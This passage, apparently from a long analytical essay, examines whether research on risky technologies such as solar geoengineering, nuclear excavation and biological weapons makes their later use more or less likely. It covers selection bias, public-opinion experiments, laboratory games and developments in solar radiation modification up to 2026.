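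Low and colleagues chose experiments partly because they were controversial or had influenced later disputes. Only five of the 21 were "marked by clear controversy", and three of those five never took place. They left out 23 experiments, all in ocean fertilisation, mostly because there was no record of controversy to analyse. This was a sensible way to study how opposition works, but using the 21 to estimate how often opponents stop an experiment would ignore a long series of research cruises that nobody tried to stop. In a later study, Sovacool, Baum and colleagues (2025) carried out 118 interviews about 20 projects, including less contentious work such as planting trees and restoring seagrass.

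### How the ending decides what gets counted

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they ended, which distorts any conclusion about what caused the ending. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives a classic example. Many scholars had studied the fast-growing economies of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, so the scholars concluded that controlling labour helped a poor country grow.

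Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour, and compared the scores with economic growth between 1960 and 1982. Among a handful of East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the wider developing world it accounted for only 7%, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. Researchers had overlooked the many stagnant countries that also repressed their workers. Geddes noted that her simple test didn't disprove the theory that repression helps growth, since other differences between countries might be hiding a real effect.

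A list of abandoned technologies has the same defect as the list of fast-growing economies. In almost every entry, somebody studied the technology and then nobody used it, which makes research look like a deterrent. Histories of successful technologies make research look like it enables use, because in nearly all of them research came first. There are also more of these histories. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies, criticizes an "innovation bias" that leads scholars to study the rise of technologies more than their fall.

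Neither kind of history includes options that an engineer considers and rejects within an afternoon, which have no budget or staff and usually leave no file. This is a serious gap because an afternoon's thought may be the most common form of research that deters use, and the one that requires the fewest resources. Both kinds of history also omit options that nobody studied or used, which are the cases needed for comparison.

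Records of abandoned AI systems show how much the source of the cases can matter. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) takes 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and controversies, and another 17 cases from a survey of people who work on AI. In five of the 17 survey cases, the organisation had carried on although the respondent thought it should have stopped.

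| Factor | Public database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Limited money, skills or time | 4 | 9 |

The database alone would suggest that ethical concerns stop AI projects, while the survey alone would suggest that organisations run out of resources or skills. Both explanations could be right for the cases they cover. Most systems in the database were already in use when their owners dropped them, so outsiders could already object. Many in the survey ended before release, when only colleagues knew about them. The survey is very small and its respondents were volunteers, so its exact figures mean little, but the contrast is too large to ignore.

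*Paired comparison and theory development* points out that researchers often should choose cases by their outcome when testing whether something is a necessary condition. To test the claim that nobody ever uses a technology without studying it first, researchers should look only at technologies in use, since a single clear exception would refute the claim. But to test whether research makes use more likely, they also need to look at unused and unstudied options.

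### An example in which research has no effect

Even a complete record can mislead if researchers choose what to study. Suppose they study 100 of 200 technical options. They prefer promising options, so these make up 60% of the studied group and only 20% of the rest. People eventually use half of the promising options and 5% of the less promising ones, whether or not anyone has studied them.

| | Studied | Not studied |
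|---|---|---|
| Promising options | 60, with 30 in use | 20, with 10 in use |
| Other options | 40, with 2 in use | 80, with 4 in use |
| Total | 100, with 32 in use | 100, with 14 in use |

Study has no effect on use in this example, but it appears to more than double the chance of use, because 32% of the studied options are in use and only 14% of the unstudied ones. The error disappears if one compares promising options only with other promising options, since half of those are in use in both columns. This is hard to do with real technologies, because they aren't labelled by how promising they were at the time, and people who already know that a technology succeeded will tend to remember it as promising.

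The same bias can hide a real deterring effect. If study halved the chance of use, people would use 15 of the 60 promising studied options and one of the other 40. That is 16%, compared with 14% for the unstudied options, so the research would appear to have slightly increased use. The bias reverses if researchers choose options because they look dangerous. Those options might have gone unused anyway, but the research would appear to have prevented their use.

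Missing records make the comparison more misleading. In the original example, 86 options are neither studied nor in use. Suppose only about 9 of these leave any trace, while every option that is studied or in use does. A historian would then find 23 unstudied options, 14 of them in use, or 61%. Since 32% of the studied options are in use, research would seem to cut the chance of use by almost half.

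Research had no effect on any of the 200 options. But 32 of the 46 options in use (70%) had been studied first, so a historian who looked only at these could conclude that research leads to use. One who looked only at the 77 unused options on record, of which 68 (88%) had been studied first, could conclude that research leads to restraint.

### Delay, overlapping causes and research that follows a threat

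An unused technology may still come into use later. If a technology has a 2% chance of coming into use each year, it has about a two-thirds chance of still being unused after 20 years and a 13% chance after a century. Geddes warns that researchers can also bias a single history by choosing when to end it. A study of iron fertilisation that ended in 2011 would have missed the release off Canada a year later, and one that ended in 2020 would have missed the plans for new trials.

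Abandoned AI systems often come back too. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from their database because the developer had only paused the system, moved it or changed a feature. Uber stopped running self-driving cars in Tempe but continued in Pittsburgh. Many survey respondents expected their organisations to return to a project given more time or staff. A careful comparison would therefore state when each case was last checked and compare technologies over equal periods.

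Several causes may each be enough to stop a technology. Suppose a failed test and a budget cut would each have ended a project, and both happen in the same month. The managers may truthfully say that the test persuaded them, but it had no deterring effect, because the budget cut would have ended the project anyway.

In Low and colleagues' cases, the participants disagree about why projects ended. Climos, a company that hoped to sell carbon credits from iron fertilisation, faced protests and distrust from scientists. When it closed in 2011, it blamed governments for failing to support a market for such credits. Environmental groups took credit for stopping the British balloon-and-hose test, while its scientists said they had cancelled it over a patent. Each side has a motive to prefer its own explanation, and counting cases can't show which is right.

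Finally, the prospect of use may cause the research, as it did when Britain began studying biological weapons because it feared a German attack. If governments start research whenever they think an attack is likely, research and attacks will tend to occur together even if the research does nothing to cause the attacks. Rising temperatures could likewise make governments more interested both in studying SRM and in using it, which would partly explain any link between the two.

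*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on bias in case studies, notes that scholars often disagree about what outcome they are explaining and which cases belong in the comparison. This is a simpler source of some disputes about selection. For example, Britain's SRM funding, which stopped in 2014 and resumed in 2025, looks like restraint if the outcome is use, but like a slippery slope if the outcome is further research.

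### What better evidence looks like

Dated documents are the most accessible kind of good evidence. They are convincing when they show what decision-makers wanted before they learned of a finding, the date they learned of it, and what they wanted afterwards. Private papers are better than speeches because their writers have less reason to invent a respectable motive. The evidence is also stronger if nothing else important changed at the same time.

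The American canal commission does well on this test, because its minutes show members turning against nuclear digging after they learned about the weak rock. But such records can't show what would have happened if the members hadn't changed their minds. The canal faced other obstacles, so the result might have been the same even if the rock had been good.

The documentary evidence is weaker for biological weapons. The American papers of 1969 don't show that evidence turned the president against weapons he had wanted, and the most important Soviet papers are still closed. Ordinary organisations may leave even fewer records, since most of the people Chappidi and Singh surveyed could not point to any specific process for deciding whether to build an AI system.

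Comparing matched cases addresses the problem in the 200-option example. The ideal pair would be equally promising, costly and popular, but only one of the two would have been studied. Neither history includes such a pair. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested nuclear excavation, so comparing them can show how institutions handle bad results but not what happens without research. Comparing chemical and biological weapons in Nixon's review has the same limit, because the Army had studied both for decades.

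Japan and Germany were wartime allies, but only Japan did extensive research on biological weapons and used them. This difference in use may not be due to the research, because Hitler took little interest in these weapons, which could explain both the lack of research and the lack of use in Germany. Funding agencies' records might contain better pairs. If an agency scores proposals and funds those above a cut-off, the projects just above and just below it should be almost equally promising. Researchers could follow both groups for 20 years and see which technologies came into use.

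A sudden halt to research can also be informative if its cause has nothing to do with the technology, because researchers can compare what happened next with what happened in a similar field where work continued. The Covid-19 pandemic, for example, delayed plans to test reflective glass beads on ice in Canada and Norway, and caused a British-led project to replace its planned trials at sea with laboratory work. Neither method was close to use, so these interruptions provide little evidence so far. The end of SCoPEx was also sudden, but it is less useful as evidence because people stopped the experiment out of opposition to SRM itself. Any later lack of use could be due to that opposition instead of the missing research.

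The Soviet Union's suspension of nuclear tests in 1989 came closer, because it apparently resulted from a wider policy on weapons. But excavation tests had ended 15 years earlier, and the country broke up two years later, so nobody can tell how much the suspension mattered.

Nixon ended offensive biological weapons research mostly for domestic reasons, so his decision could have been a test of whether American work was driving the Soviet programme. The Soviet programme expanded soon afterwards, but this is weak evidence that it did not depend on continuing American research, because the United States had given Moscow false reports that the research was still going on.

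## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to research

Researchers can choose at random which people read about a technology. If two large groups differ only in what they have read, any difference in their later answers must come from the reading or from chance. The histories lack this comparison because nobody can choose at random which governments study a technology.

Most of the relevant experiments concern SRM, and most test for moral hazard, a term from insurance. People with fire insurance may take less care to prevent fires, and similarly, people who hear that SRM could cool the planet may do less to cut emissions. But willingness to cut emissions is separate from support for using SRM, since a person could want both or neither. Moral hazard makes the use of SRM more likely only indirectly, by worsening climate damage, as in the model by Quaas and colleagues.

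### Whether people still want to cut emissions

In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England. One group read a news story in which scientists called for investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter emissions limits. A second read that scientists wanted the stricter limits. A third read about a town's rules on paying for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same alarming article about climate change and answered questions.

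The geoengineering group was more concerned about climate change than the traffic-light group by 0.13 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to roughly the 55th percentile of concern. In Issues in Science and Technology, Bodansky and Parker called the result "remarkable", but they described it as a comparison with the group that had read about limiting pollution. That group's concern fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment gives little reason to think that hearing about geoengineering worries people more than hearing about emissions limits.

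The news story also covered machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the effect may not be due to SRM. *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (Skuce, 2015) objected that the story misrepresented what scientists think about geoengineering.

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reviews later studies and finds mixed results. Raimi and colleagues found that Americans who read about geoengineering became less supportive of emissions cuts, though the size of the effect depended on how the text described solar radiation management. Merk and colleagues found that Germans became more willing to pay for cuts, and Cherry and colleagues found that support for a carbon tax rose. Fairbrother found no effect on British people's willingness to pay taxes.

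Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo then ran their own experiment with 2,284 Americans. Each participant read three short texts, two of them on abortion and gene editing to hide that the study was about climate change. The third was about either SRM, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants could give a charity up to 30 pence they had earned in the study and click on a link to a real petition.

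| Outcome | Read about SRM | Read about cutting emissions | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Reading about SRM had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, compared with reading about racism. The data rule out a change of more than about 5 percentage points in the share of people giving to the climate charity. But only about 15% gave to it, so the share could still have fallen by almost a third.

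The last row raises a milder worry, that attention to SRM could do harm by displacing attention to emissions. People who read about cutting emissions were 0.2 points more inclined to cut their own than people who read about SRM. The main analysis did not test this difference, and picking it out afterwards because it was the largest exaggerates its importance. If the difference is real, it arose mostly because the text on cutting emissions encouraged people, rather than because the SRM text put them off.

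In the largest experiment, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner (2024) showed climate messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured whether they supported the mission of a large American environmental charity. Mentioning SRM or carbon removal neither raised nor lowered support much, except when the messenger or the framing was extreme. How someone presents SRM may therefore matter more than whether they mention it.

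### Support for research and support for use

None of these experiments measured whether participants thought anyone should use SRM. In some surveys, the same people answered both that question and one about research.

*Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies* (Baum, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries. Each person rated either SRM or one of two groups of carbon dioxide removal methods. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 5 (fully support), small field trials scored 3.89 on average, modelling and laboratory research 3.73, and broad deployment 3.70.

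Few people seem to support research into a technology while reserving judgement about its use, as many should if they saw research as a way of deciding whether to use it. Baum and colleagues found that answers to the three questions were so closely correlated that they averaged them into a single score for most of their analysis. Accepting research may lead people to accept use, but a simpler explanation is that people have one overall feeling about a technology and report it whichever question they are asked.

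These averages cover ten technologies, including tree planting, which was the most popular. SRM was among the least popular, so the preference for field trials may not apply to it. Other surveys suggest that it doesn't:

- Carlisle and colleagues, whose work *Exploring cross-national public support for the use of enhanced weathering* describes, found mixed support for small trials in Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Support was lower for SRM than for carbon removal, and many people neither agreed nor disagreed that trials should happen.
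- Many Europeans draw a clear line between indoor and outdoor research, according to a think tank's brief, CFG's *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification*. They generally accept research if it meets conditions such as independent review.
- Buck, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*, surveyed 3,076 Americans and found more opposition than support even for research. People strongly preferred universities to do it.

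A smaller American survey, *Understanding Public and Expert Perspectives on Solar Radiation Modification* (Cherry, Kallbekken and McEvoy, 2025), asked 1,022 people about SRM alone. It covered funding research on stratospheric aerosol injection and using it in a climate emergency. In the preliminary results, people who disliked risk were less supportive of both, while people who strongly preferred money now to more money later were more supportive. The question about use described an emergency that was "too late to avoid with conventional mitigation techniques", which probably made people more willing to agree.

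Cherry and his co-authors also found that the temperatures of 2024 and the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement increased support for both research and emergency use. *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering* found that people in Singapore and the United States who had come across more information about climate change were more likely to favour SRM. Alarm about the climate could therefore increase support for both research and use, without either attitude causing the other.

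A better experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about SRM, tell some people that a field trial had gone ahead and others that its organisers had cancelled it, and then ask whether governments should ever use SRM. They could also vary whether the trial's results were reassuring or alarming. This would measure both enabling and deterring effects on public opinion, which none of the experiments above did.

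### Games in which one player can act alone

Laboratory games measure what people do when money is at stake. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, recruited 144 students in Bologna, who played in teams of two. The instructions never mentioned the climate. In the main part of the game, six teams each decided how much to add to a shared total, which stood for the amount of cooling. Two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. In each round a team earned:

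150 − 4 × its own contribution − 10 × the distance between the total and its ideal

A team that wants a total of 10 pays 4 for each unit it adds and gains 10 from each, until the total reaches 10. The other teams would prefer a lower total but can't remove units. So the total should reach 10, although the six teams together would earn the most at 6. Economists call this free-driving, because the player who wants the most sets the level for everyone.

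The total averaged 9.8, and the two teams that wanted the most cooling contributed 86% of it. They earned about 65% more than the teams that wanted the least. The group as a whole earned 82% of the maximum possible.

In a second version, teams could also subtract from the total, as a country might by releasing something to warm the planet. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but it varied widely from round to round. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases and zero or less in about 23%. Combined earnings fell to 34% of the best possible, mostly because teams misjudged what the others would do.

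*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) reports a game played by 120 American students in groups of three. Each round, every player had 100 units of play money to keep or invest in cutting emissions. After five rounds, 57 of the players could also choose a level of SRM at no cost, and the highest level anyone chose applied to their whole group.

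Players with the option to use SRM invested more in cutting emissions (41.0 units) than players without it (32.6 units). They may have wanted to reduce the need for SRM before somebody else overused it. But they still used about 25% more SRM than was best for the group. The option therefore led to overuse without producing moral hazard, so a study of one outcome can't replace a study of the other.

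The keenest player in these games goes too far even though everyone knows exactly what the action will do. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this overuse doesn't depend on anyone's mistake. Research can correct mistaken estimates, but it can't settle countries' disagreement over what temperature they want.

Both games gave players a working technology whose effects were certain, so there were no research findings that could have deterred them. The games can therefore show how people use a technology once it exists, but not whether learning about its dangers would stop them from using it. Unlike governments, players also had no way to punish one another outside the game.

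### Delegates, scientists and the global South

In *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2025) surveyed delegates to the United Nations climate conferences of 2021 and 2022, 622 of whom completed the questionnaire. Respondents expected a country that acted alone on solar radiation modification (SRM) to provoke a response. They thought diplomatic sanctions were the most likely, but gave military action more than a trivial chance.

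Among delegates who opposed stratospheric aerosol injection, 81% called it too risky and 68% feared it would crowd out emissions cuts. Among supporters, 61% said it would buy time. Delegates from the global South supported developing SRM, negotiating over it and using it in an emergency more than delegates from the North did.

The survey also covered normalisation. Cherry and his co-authors report that Northern delegates were more likely to think that formally including SRM in climate negotiations would lead to its use, while delegates from governmental organisations were less likely to think so. Those officials may know better how hard it is to get governments to act, or they may underestimate the momentum of processes they take part in.

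The public in the global South is also more favourable. Among people asked about SRM in the survey by Baum and colleagues, about 61% in the South wanted national funding for research and development, compared with about 45% in the North. Southern respondents were also more worried that SRM would divide risks unfairly between rich and poor countries and weaken the motivation to cut emissions. Much of the difference in support was associated with age, since Southern respondents averaged 37 and Northern ones 45. A separate study in 20 countries, described in EP Groningen's *What does the general public think about solar radiation modification*, also found SRM more acceptable in the South. Across all the countries, people reluctantly accepted that it might be needed as a last resort.

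*New Scientist* invited nearly 800 contributors to the latest Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessment to take a survey, and 120 replied (Dinneen and Cuff, *Climate scientists expect attempts to dim the sun by 2100*, 2025). According to SRM360's *Experts weigh in on SRM*, 66% of respondents expected countries or private groups to attempt large-scale SRM this century, and 68% were concerned that it would reduce support for cutting emissions. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages may not represent everyone invited.

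SRM360 reports that one in three respondents had become more supportive of SRM research because of poor progress on emissions. This again suggests that the state of the climate, rather than any research finding, caused the change.

### Readers, officials and investors

Survey respondents usually first hear of SRM in the survey itself. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification: a public dialogue* (2026) reports that participants in a British public dialogue began with very little awareness of it, and that those less convinced of climate change were more likely to have heard of it. Opinions formed within minutes may not last, and Baum and colleagues warn that some of the answers they collected may be "pseudo-opinions".

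Bodansky and Parker concede that the people who decide whether to use a technology may also react differently from the public. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate game by Andrews and colleagues in which players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. Real policymakers could similarly hold back or promote research because they misjudge how the public will respond.

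The mechanisms by which research might lead to use take years and work through people with something to lose. Reading a paragraph about SRM can't create a research constituency or a sunk cost. A public survey also wouldn't have revealed the clay shale in Panama or the lobbying by Soviet biologists.

Career concerns may already affect which experts study SRM. One in ten scientists in the *New Scientist* survey said they had avoided contributing to SRM research to protect their reputations. If those who stay away are more sceptical than those who take part, the field will look favourable to SRM even if the work changes nobody's mind. To separate the effect of who joins from the effect of the work itself, researchers would have to question scientists and officials before they join a programme and again years later, and compare them with similar applicants who went elsewhere.

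## Solar radiation modification since 2021: research, bans and private money

British funding for SRM research ended in 2014, which Bodansky and Parker cited as evidence against a slippery slope, and resumed in 2025 with ARIA's £56.8 million programme. Some expertise carried over, since Matthew Watson, who led the earlier balloon-and-hose project, now leads an ARIA team that flies drones through volcanic eruptions to study the particles. But Symes, the programme's director, came to it after 15 years working on sustainable fuels, and the continued warming he cites would have been a reason to fund SRM research even if Britain had never done any. Symes also points out that the field is attracting venture capital and new companies, and he thinks the public needs research free of any profit motive.

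ARIA is paying for five outdoor experiments, but only the one on sea ice has taken place with its money so far.

| Experiment | Place | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it | Northern Canada | First year finished; could grow from 0.1 to 1 square kilometre |
| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds | Great Barrier Reef | Builds on earlier Australian tests |
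| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds | Britain | Nothing outdoors before 2028, and only with more funding |
| Electrically charging a patch of fog the size of a tennis court | Three possible British sites | Team hopes for approval to start in winter 2027 |
| Carrying mineral dust through the stratosphere in a container | Undecided | Still in design |

Each team must get an independent assessment of the environmental and legal effects and discuss its plans with local people. A committee of outside experts then makes a public recommendation. ARIA's leaders make the final decision and have promised to explain why if they overrule the committee. ARIA is judging experiments that it chose to fund, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Plowshare, though far more openly. Patents were one reason the balloon-and-hose test was cancelled, and ARIA's teams have pledged to let other researchers use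 theirs for free and to publish all their data.

### Two experiments that opponents stopped

Harvard scientists began SCoPEx in 2015, mostly with money from foundations and philanthropists, according to Poulin. They wanted to release a little calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a balloon with propellers. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the project, said the balloon could stay with a small volume of air and observe it for a day or more, which an aircraft could not do.

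The flight planned for Kiruna, in Arctic Sweden, in 2021 was meant to test equipment and would have released nothing. The Saami Council and environmental groups opposed the technology and complained about the lack of consultation. The team suspended the flight, then abandoned the project, SCoPEx, in March 2024. Scientific American reported that the project's advisory committee published its final report the same day, urging scientists to engage with the communities their experiments might affect. A representative of the Indigenous Environmental Network celebrated the end of SCoPEx and called solar radiation modification a violation of Indigenous rights.

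No scientific finding ended SCoPEx, which stopped before it produced any about its particles. Nearly the same happened to the sea-salt experiment in Alameda, California, where a University of Washington team had run its sprayer for only about 20 minutes when the city halted the work in 2024. The city council, which had learned of the project from *The New York Times*, voted unanimously to stop it, even though consultants hired by the city had found no measurable health risk from the spray.

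Researchers on the Great Barrier Reef have sprayed seawater from a barge since 2016 to learn how to brighten clouds, which was also the Alameda team's basic purpose. Critics call the reef work costly and impractical, but nobody has stopped it. The Australian government pays for most of it, and it aims to protect coral that Australians care about. This fits Low and colleagues' finding that experiments with a local benefit met less opposition. People in Alameda had no such benefit to weigh against their annoyance at learning about the experiment from a newspaper.

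### Restrictions and the motives behind them

Lack of consent also explains Mexico's reaction to Make Sunsets, a start-up that sells "cooling credits". The company launched its first balloons of sulphur dioxide there in 2022. Early the next year the Mexican government announced that it would ban SRM, and complained that nobody had notified it or asked its permission.

Other opponents worry mainly about the risks of large-scale use and who would control it. Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for an international non-use agreement, under which governments would stop funding SRM research and forbid outdoor experiments. They think the effects are too uncertain and that no existing institution could govern SRM fairly. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) reports on legal research concluding that international law weighs against using SRM.

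Governments have not agreed on a global rule. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, Switzerland proposed that an expert group review SRM. African countries and several others wanted the assembly to support non-use instead, but other governments refused. Switzerland withdrew its proposal, so the assembly neither encouraged nor restricted research. According to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026), the Council of the European Union called in 2026 for a moratorium on the use of SRM but not on research, citing risks to the climate, the environment and international security.

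Some American states have gone further. Tennessee banned SRM in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), a newsletter, describes a University of Houston report that counted 133 bills in 38 states between 2023 and mid-2026. The count covers weather modification as well as SRM, so it includes attempts to stop cloud seeding, an old method of encouraging rain. The report recommends that states issue permits for research instead of banning it.

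Many supporters of these bills believe in "chemtrails", the false idea that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals sprayed in secret. The GeoFight, a group that three lawyers founded in February 2026 to fight SRM through lawsuits and petitions, has linked SRM to chemtrails. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, has had to explain on its website that nobody has used SRM on a large scale and that the government does not test it outdoors.

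Chemtrail beliefs date from the 1990s, before most SRM research, so the research did not create them. But a company with a real plan to spray particles probably makes them easier to spread, and The GeoFight has targeted one such company. Research findings are unlikely to change the minds of people who think the spraying started long ago. The bans in three states are therefore poor evidence for Bodansky and Parker's view that research exposes bad ideas. The bans make both experiments and use harder there, but they would give the states little protection, since particles released elsewhere in the stratosphere would still spread over them.

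Some American conservatives favour the research. George David Banks, an energy adviser in President Trump's first term, told a conference in 2026 that SRM could be an "insurance policy" that let people keep using fossil fuels for a time. He presented this as an advantage, but many opponents fear it as a moral hazard.

### Counting the money

In *Who Funds and Who Pays*, the most detailed count of SRM funding, Sanborn and Sapinski found that known annual spending rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The number of known payments rose from 16 to 100. Spending totaled over $128 million across the six years and averaged about $15 million a year from 2021 to 2024.

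Most of the tenfold rise came from one British agency, ARIA, whose programme accounts for over $55 million of the 2025 figure. Without that programme, known spending in 2025 would have been perhaps $5 million to $10 million, not much more than in 2020. Private funding may still have grown, because fewer than half of the payments in the database have a known value, and many foundations don't disclose theirs. Sanborn and Sapinski think the real total is at least three to four times higher.

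The Heinrich Böll Foundation, the German political foundation that published Sanborn and Sapinski's figures, wants SRM funding to end and has given money to groups that campaign against it. Chalmin, a researcher who writes for the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, estimates that funding almost tripled in 2025. Campaigners may prefer high figures because a fast-growing industry is more alarming, and SRM fundraisers may prefer them because donors like to join something that is growing. These motives don't make the figures wrong, but they are reasons to check what a total includes. Sanborn and Sapinski's total for 2025, for example, appears to leave out the $60 million that one start-up raised that year.

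In their breakdown, nine-tenths of the recipients were universities or government research bodies. Nearly all the payments to groups that promote awareness of SRM or argue for it came from private sources, and more than half of the private funders had made their money in technology. Sanborn and Sapinski suspect that these donors want to protect their businesses from rapid cuts in energy use, but the payment data don't establish the donors' motives.

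### Stardust

The start-up that raised $60 million is Stardust Solutions, which is headquartered near Tel Aviv and registered in the United States. Three Israeli physicists founded it in early 2023. It has raised $75 million in all, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). Its backers include Lowercarbon Capital, a climate investment firm, and the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family.

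Stardust wants governments as customers and has hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby in Washington. Hiar (2026), in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, reports that a 2023 presentation to investors forecast full-scale use by 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. The company says the presentation is out of date. Hiar (2026), in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, reports that the company says it would take part in SRM only if governments decided to go ahead, and that in April 2026 it published safety guidelines and described its own principles as a voluntary code of conduct. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness in SRM decisions, objected that a company can't write its own principles "and then applaud themselves for following them".

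For three years Stardust kept its particles secret, and scientists had to sign non-disclosure agreements to study them. In May 2026 it revealed that they are tiny spheres of amorphous silica, a common food additive. A second version has a calcium carbonate core. *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle* (Geoengineering News, 2026) collects summaries of the company's papers, which cover much more than safety. One reports a way to stop the particles from clumping, which raises the share of the powder that comes out small enough from 10% to between 50% and 85% by weight.

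Another paper considers how to manufacture the particles, and estimates that a plant could expand from 100 tonnes a year to 250,000 tonnes in about five years. Reflecting about 1% of sunlight would take 10 million tonnes a year. At $5 per kilogram, which the paper considers plausible, the particles alone would cost $50 billion a year. In a third paper, Stardust employees and their legal adviser call using this technology "premature". They may mean it, but the manufacturing study would also help anyone who wanted to use it now.

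Stardust's outdoor work has been hard to follow. According to the 2023 presentation, the company had already released "test particles" at low altitude. SRM360's *Stardust* reports the company as saying that these were only equipment checks with materials such as the white smoke used in air shows. The company then planned tests from April 2026 in which a modified jet would fly at about 18 kilometres, draw in air and mix it with particles on board, without releasing any particles.

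There is no public evidence that these tests took place. In February, Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told the German broadcaster DW that there would be no outdoor testing for now (*Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering*, 2026). In April, a critic at Reflective still thought the tests were about to begin, according to SRM360. The tracker later recorded that the company had no current plans for any. Nobody outside Stardust seems to know whether the reasons for the delay were technical, financial or political, so it would be a mistake to credit the delay to the company's critics or its findings.

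Make Sunsets is much smaller and less cautious. After Mexico's announcement it moved its launches to Nevada and California. The EPA demanded information from it in April 2025, but the launches continued, and the company said it had released 213 balloons by February 2026. Most SRM researchers dislike the company because they think it discredits their work.

### Whether research built a constituency

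Some people and organisations now have a stake in further work on SRM, and some of them say openly that they want more. The organisers of the October 2026 summit in Reykjavik hoped to "grow the field by orders of magnitude" in money and people by 2035, according to SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*. By "the field" they meant several ways of limiting climate disasters, including SRM. The summit's host was a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, which has raised $6.5 million for research on interventions in the Arctic and published the report *Building Permission Space & Narrative Framing for Climate Stabilization*. The University of Chicago has advertised for an engineer to "bridge the gaps between academic modeling and factual engineering planning".

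The best evidence that research helped to create this constituency comes from Stardust's founders. In Heatmap's *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*, they said that two documents had changed their thinking. One was a 1997 newspaper article by Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted nuclear harbours in Alaska. The other was a 2021 report by the US National Academies, which recommended a federal research programme on SRM but said the programme should be a minor part of climate research and no substitute for cutting emissions. The founders instead started a private company that hopes to sell a product. He Jiankui likewise found encouragement in a cautious Academies report on gene editing.

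But the founders also said they were already looking for an answer to climate change because governments were so far from their targets. Teller's article was more than 25 years old by then, so they could have found the idea without the Academies. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised the Reykjavik summit, gave a similar reason for the field's growth. He told Heatmap News that existing plans could no longer keep the climate safe, and that Trump's second election had been "a nail in the coffin". If he is right, warming and politics would have drawn people to SRM even with less research, though perhaps fewer people with vaguer plans.

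The field may be larger than it looks. Interviews for ARC's *Observations from the climate stabilization field* suggested that many specialists privately support the research but fear that saying so would hurt their careers. ARC, the programme that ran the summit, has an interest in this being true. Opinions differed even among those who attended. Talati's group wrote in DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* that it left with "mixed feelings" about where the field was going.

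Research has also built a constituency against SRM. The Heinrich Böll Foundation has followed the subject since 2010 and supports a network of opponents, who also need money and staff. Official bodies discuss SRM more than they used to, which is one sign of Tang's normalisation pathway. India's main government think tank set up a working group on it in 2026, and the British Parliament's science office published a briefing. But few official recommendations have moved towards using SRM. The European Union wants a moratorium, and the Scottish government said in 2026 that it does not support SRM.

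### Whether blocking open research moved it to companies

Some supporters of public research blame the lack of it for the rise of private firms. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an American campaign group, said in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* that the federal government's failure to invest had let private companies shape the field. Hannah Safford, a former White House climate adviser, made a similar point about government neglect.

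The dates do not support the strongest form of this claim. Stardust started in early 2023, and Make Sunsets started before that. SCoPEx did not formally end until 2024, the same year Alameda's council acted, so neither event can explain why the companies exist. Only the suspension of the Swedish flight in 2021 came early enough, and Stardust's founders don't mention it in their account to Heatmap.

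If open research had moved into companies, some of its people or money should have moved too. Many of Stardust's roughly 25 employees came from Israeli government projects. David Keith, who helped to plan SCoPEx, went to the University of Chicago, and argues that companies should stay out of SRM because they tend to exaggerate the benefits of what they sell. Venture capitalists want a return, so they would be unlikely to have paid for Harvard's balloon experiment instead. Lazard (2026) suggests in *Planetary Power* that interest is growing because governments and companies increasingly want a strategic advantage. They would have that motive even if nobody had stopped an experiment.

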